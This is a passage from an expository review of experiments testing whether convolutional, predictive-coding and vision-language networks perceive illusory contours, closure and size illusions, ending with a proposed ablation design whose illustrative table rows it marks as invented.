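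Shuffling the tiles destroys the outlet as well as the face, so a model that answers "human" only when the image contains an intact object would show part of the same drop. The backgrounds are intact but may not contain a whole object. Photographs of similar objects in which nobody sees a face would be a better control.

### Finding the pixels that matter

People see an illusory square between four discs with missing wedges. Baker and colleagues, who concluded that convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours, used a version in which the discs are turned slightly, so that the sides of the square seem to curve outwards ("fat") or inwards ("thin"). An observer could tell the two apart by the curve of the illusory sides or by the angles of the wedges, and accuracy alone wouldn't show which cue the observer had used.

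A classification image can show it. The experimenter adds new random noise to every pixel on each trial, sorts the trials by the picture and the answer, and averages the noise in each group. For each pixel, the result is

CI = (fat, answered "fat" + thin, answered "fat") − (thin, answered "thin" + fat, answered "thin")

where each term is the pixel's average noise in that group. Suppose that extra brightness at some pixel favours "fat", and the four averages are 0.01, 0.03, −0.01 and −0.03. The result is 0.04 − (−0.04) = 0.08. The averages are larger for wrong answers because the noise had to outweigh the picture. For a pixel that doesn't affect the answer, all four averages are close to zero, and so is the result.

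Baker and colleagues replaced AlexNet's output layer with a single "fat or thin" unit. They trained its connections on 22,000 pictures in which real curved lines joined the discs, so the space between the discs contained information useful for the task. They lowered the contrast until the network was right about 75% of the time, and ran 100,000 trials with the lines and 100,000 without. The network tended to answer "fat" too often, so they also measured how strongly each pixel's noise correlated with the activity that determined its answer, which avoids this bias.

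When the lines were present, both the lines and the discs influenced the answer, but without the lines, only the discs did. In an earlier experiment with people, noise in the empty space between the discs also influenced the answers, as if there were a contour there.

The method assumes that the observer adds up pixels with fixed weights. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks don't work this way, and their results confirm it, because fixed weights would have produced the same map with and without the lines. Each map therefore applies only to the kind of picture that produced it. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because they saw each picture for only half a second and might have relied more on the discs with more time. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the retrained network judged this figure by its discs.

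### Looking for closure inside the network

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, objected that a classification image shows which parts of the picture matter but not what the network represents internally. Closure is the tendency to see separate fragments as one complete shape. They tested for it with three corners of a triangle, which either lined up or pointed in the wrong directions, and compared the activations for each version with those for a complete triangle:

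closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.8 to the complete triangle and the disordered corners have 0.6, closure is the difference, 0.2. The complete triangle always had a different orientation and position from the fragments, so overlapping pixels could not explain the result.

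In Inception, an ImageNet classifier, closure rose as the visible part of each side grew from about 5% to 50%. A network of the same design trained on random noise showed zero closure, and a network trained on photographs with rearranged pixels showed no closure effect. An untrained network and one trained on shuffled labels showed weaker closure. Training on meaningful photographs and labels therefore contributes to the effect, although the network's design produces some of it.

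The measure doesn't show what the aligned corners and the triangle have in common. Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* that the shared feature may be the correctly oriented corners rather than any contour between them. A network that registered only three inward-pointing corners would also get a positive score.

The result also depends on the figure and the measure. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Closure*, repeated the test on nine convolutional networks. With line fragments, seven showed closure, two of them only weakly. With discs in place of the line fragments, six did, all weakly. They then tried a second measure, which starts with two pictures that differ in their two shapes and adds the same two shapes to both. After the addition, the four shapes in one picture line up as a square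 and those in the other don't. If D is the distance between the network's activations for the two pictures, the measure is

effect = (D after − D before) / (D after + D before)

A positive value means that adding identical shapes to the two pictures made them easier to tell apart. Eight networks had positive values with line fragments and five with discs, provided the gaps were small enough. Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed closure in all four tests. ResNet-50 showed no closure by Kim and colleagues' measure, but it did by the second measure with both kinds of figure.

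Similarity between a network's responses and human perception is better evidence when it fits a more specific prediction. In the scintillating grid, people see black smudges inside white discs where grey bars cross. *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid* (Sun and Dekel, 2021) tests the prediction that a network with a similar illusion should treat white discs as more like black discs than like some greys. As the discs were darkened, the distance from the original picture in VGG-19's activations grew until the discs were mid-grey, then shrank. Without the bars, the distance showed no such reversal on average. The peak could also arise because mid-grey discs blend into the grey bars, making that picture unusually different from the original. But the effect was weaker with wavy bars, which weaken the illusion in people, even though discs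 can blend into those too.

### A network with feedback

Pang and colleagues tested whether a network would treat an illusory square as a real one. Plain convolutional networks run in one direction. In theirs, each layer also predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network repeatedly adjusts its activity:

new activity = 0.2 × input from below + 0.1 × prediction from above + 0.7 × old activity − correction

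The correction reduces errors in predicting the layer below. The network first learned to reconstruct small photographs. Pang and colleagues then trained the whole network to distinguish real squares from sets of four discs with wedges facing in random directions. The training pictures included neither the arrangement with all the wedges facing inwards, which gives people the illusion of a square, nor the one with all the wedges facing outwards, which doesn't.

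After 100 adjustments, the network gave "square" an average probability of 0.478 for the inward discs and 0.201 for the outward ones. Both probabilities were close to zero before any adjustments and in three one-way networks built for comparison. The outward discs are a useful control because they were equally unfamiliar. Their 0.201 suggests that the adjustments made "square" more likely for an unfamiliar arrangement even without an illusion, so only the difference of 0.277 is evidence for the illusory square.

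The predictions for the lowest layer also form a picture. With dark discs, the area inside the illusory square was brighter than the area outside by about 2% of the full brightness range. This difference was 5 to 10 times as large as for the other arrangements. A real square would give a difference of 30% to 60%. People also see the illusory square as brighter than its surroundings.

### Size at one place or across a layer

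In *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) tested networks trained on ImageNet with illusions in which the surroundings change how large something looks, such as the Müller-Lyer lines and the Ebbinghaus illusion, where a disc looks smaller among large discs than among small ones. Responses at the target's location increased with its physical size and did not depend on the surroundings. But when Jang and Sinha decoded size from patterns of activity across whole layers, the deeper layers showed errors like those people make.

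The results are preliminary, and the conference abstract gives no figures. The two findings are compatible, because a decoder can combine activity from the target with activity from its surroundings. But the combination may have little to do with the human illusion. For example, a decoder that estimates size from the total extent of everything near the target would give a longer estimate for a Müller-Lyer line with outward tails, which people also see as longer. It would also give a larger estimate for a disc among large discs, which people see as smaller. If the decoder matched people on both illusions, that would rule out this explanation.

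How the decoder is trained also matters. Biscione and colleagues provide pictures with all the parts of an illusion in scrambled positions, so that a decoder can learn to measure the target and ignore the other parts. Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024), in *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise horizontal bars without any illusion present. The networks then made human-like errors on bars that only look tilted, although the training had not taught them to make those errors.

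### Whether the results conflict

These methods test different senses of "perceives". The similarity measures and Jang and Sinha's decoding test whether a network's activations contain information about a shape or size in its context. Baker and colleagues tested whether a network's answer depends on the part of the image where people see a contour. Pang and colleagues came closest to testing for a false representation, because the output that identifies real squares also responded to an illusory one.

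Most of the apparent conflict then disappears. A network's activations can distinguish aligned corners from disordered ones even if its answer depends only on the corners. Pang and colleagues' one-way networks almost never treated the illusory square as real, which agrees with Baker and colleagues' results. The illusory shapes that Kobayashi and Nishida reconstructed came from early layers, so they are compatible with both results.

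*Finding Closure* uses two measures that test for information about the arrangement, but they gave conflicting results for ResNet-50. One measures similarity to a complete shape, and the other measures how much the added shapes increase a difference. A network may pass one test and fail the other, so "closure" needs a more precise definition before either test can show whether a network has it.

The experiments also tested different systems. Kim and colleagues did not change their classifier's weights. Baker and colleagues trained a new output, so their result shows what that output learned to use from AlexNet's activations, not what AlexNet uses to recognise photographs. Pang and colleagues retrained every layer on simple shapes, but when they used settings that favoured the illusion, networks trained only on photographs also produced the brighter square, so training on shapes can't be the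 whole explanation.

### Unfamiliar pictures and familiar illusions

All these figures look very different from the photographs that classifiers learn from, so a network that fails to fill in a contour between flat black discs might still complete the outline of a dog behind a fence. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used more natural pictures, made by an image generator, to test how well 86 networks recognise objects by their overall arrangement, but these pictures may cover only some of the possible arrangements.

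Models that have learned from text may recognise a famous illusion and repeat what people say about it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered classic illusions so that the correct answer changed. GPT-5 answered correctly for 91.7% of the original pictures but only 4.5% of the altered ones. On matching pictures without the parts that cause the illusion, the alterations lowered its accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore had some trouble seeing the alterations, but familiarity with the illusions probably explains much of the larger drop on the illusion pictures.

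For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew new versions of 25 illusions, reversed versions, and controls without the illusion. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named one of the Müller-Lyer lines as longer, it always chose the one that people see as longer, even when the tails were reversed. This is good evidence that the tails influenced its answer. But the two models tested reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers about discs with outward-facing wedges, where people see no triangle. Their reports of a triangle in the real illusion are therefore poor evidence that they registered illusory contours.

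The wording of the question changed the answers here too. When Watanabe asked for the physical facts, the models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time. When the question stated the true answer and then asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time. People also still see an illusion after measuring the lines, but the models may only have learned how people describe such pictures. This explanation can't apply to a plain classifier, which has never read such descriptions.

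### Adding an ablation

An ablation can show which part of a network its response to such a picture depends on. When Pang and colleagues set the weight on predictions from higher layers to zero, the illusion disappeared. This also raised the weight on old activity from 0.7 to 0.8, but they got the same result when they trained new networks without the predictions. Those networks had learned to work without feedback, so the result can't come from disrupting a network trained to use it.

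A second ablation removed the correction term. The illusory square became much brighter in the reconstructed picture, but the network's probability for "square" hardly changed. The picture influences the rest of the network only through that term, so the network doesn't need the picture to answer "square". The picture alone would have been a poor guide to how strongly the network's answer reflected the illusion.

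The pareidolia pictures would make a good test of face units. Suppose removing these units from LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder lowers the model's rate of "human" answers for the face-like regions from 59% to 25%. The model may have lost information about the arrangement, or it may just be less likely to answer "human" whatever the image. The shuffled regions could help separate these possibilities. The first row of the table uses the measured rates, and the other two rows are invented.

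| | Region | Shuffled region | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 59% | 25% | 34 points | 0.9 |
| Arrangement no longer matters | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 0 |
| Less willing to answer "human" | 25% | 6% | 19 points | 0.9 |

The answers for the regions are the same in the last two rows. The difference in percentage points shrinks in both, so a change in bias alone could look like a partial loss of information. Sensitivity (d′) distinguishes the two rows. An unchanged d′ would be ambiguous, as in the Müller-Lyer simulation, but a d′ of zero would show that the answers no longer depended on the arrangement.

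The experimenter should then repeat the test, ablating the same number of other units instead. If d′ falls to zero only when the face units are ablated, the model needs information in their output to distinguish a face-like arrangement from the same tiles in a different order.
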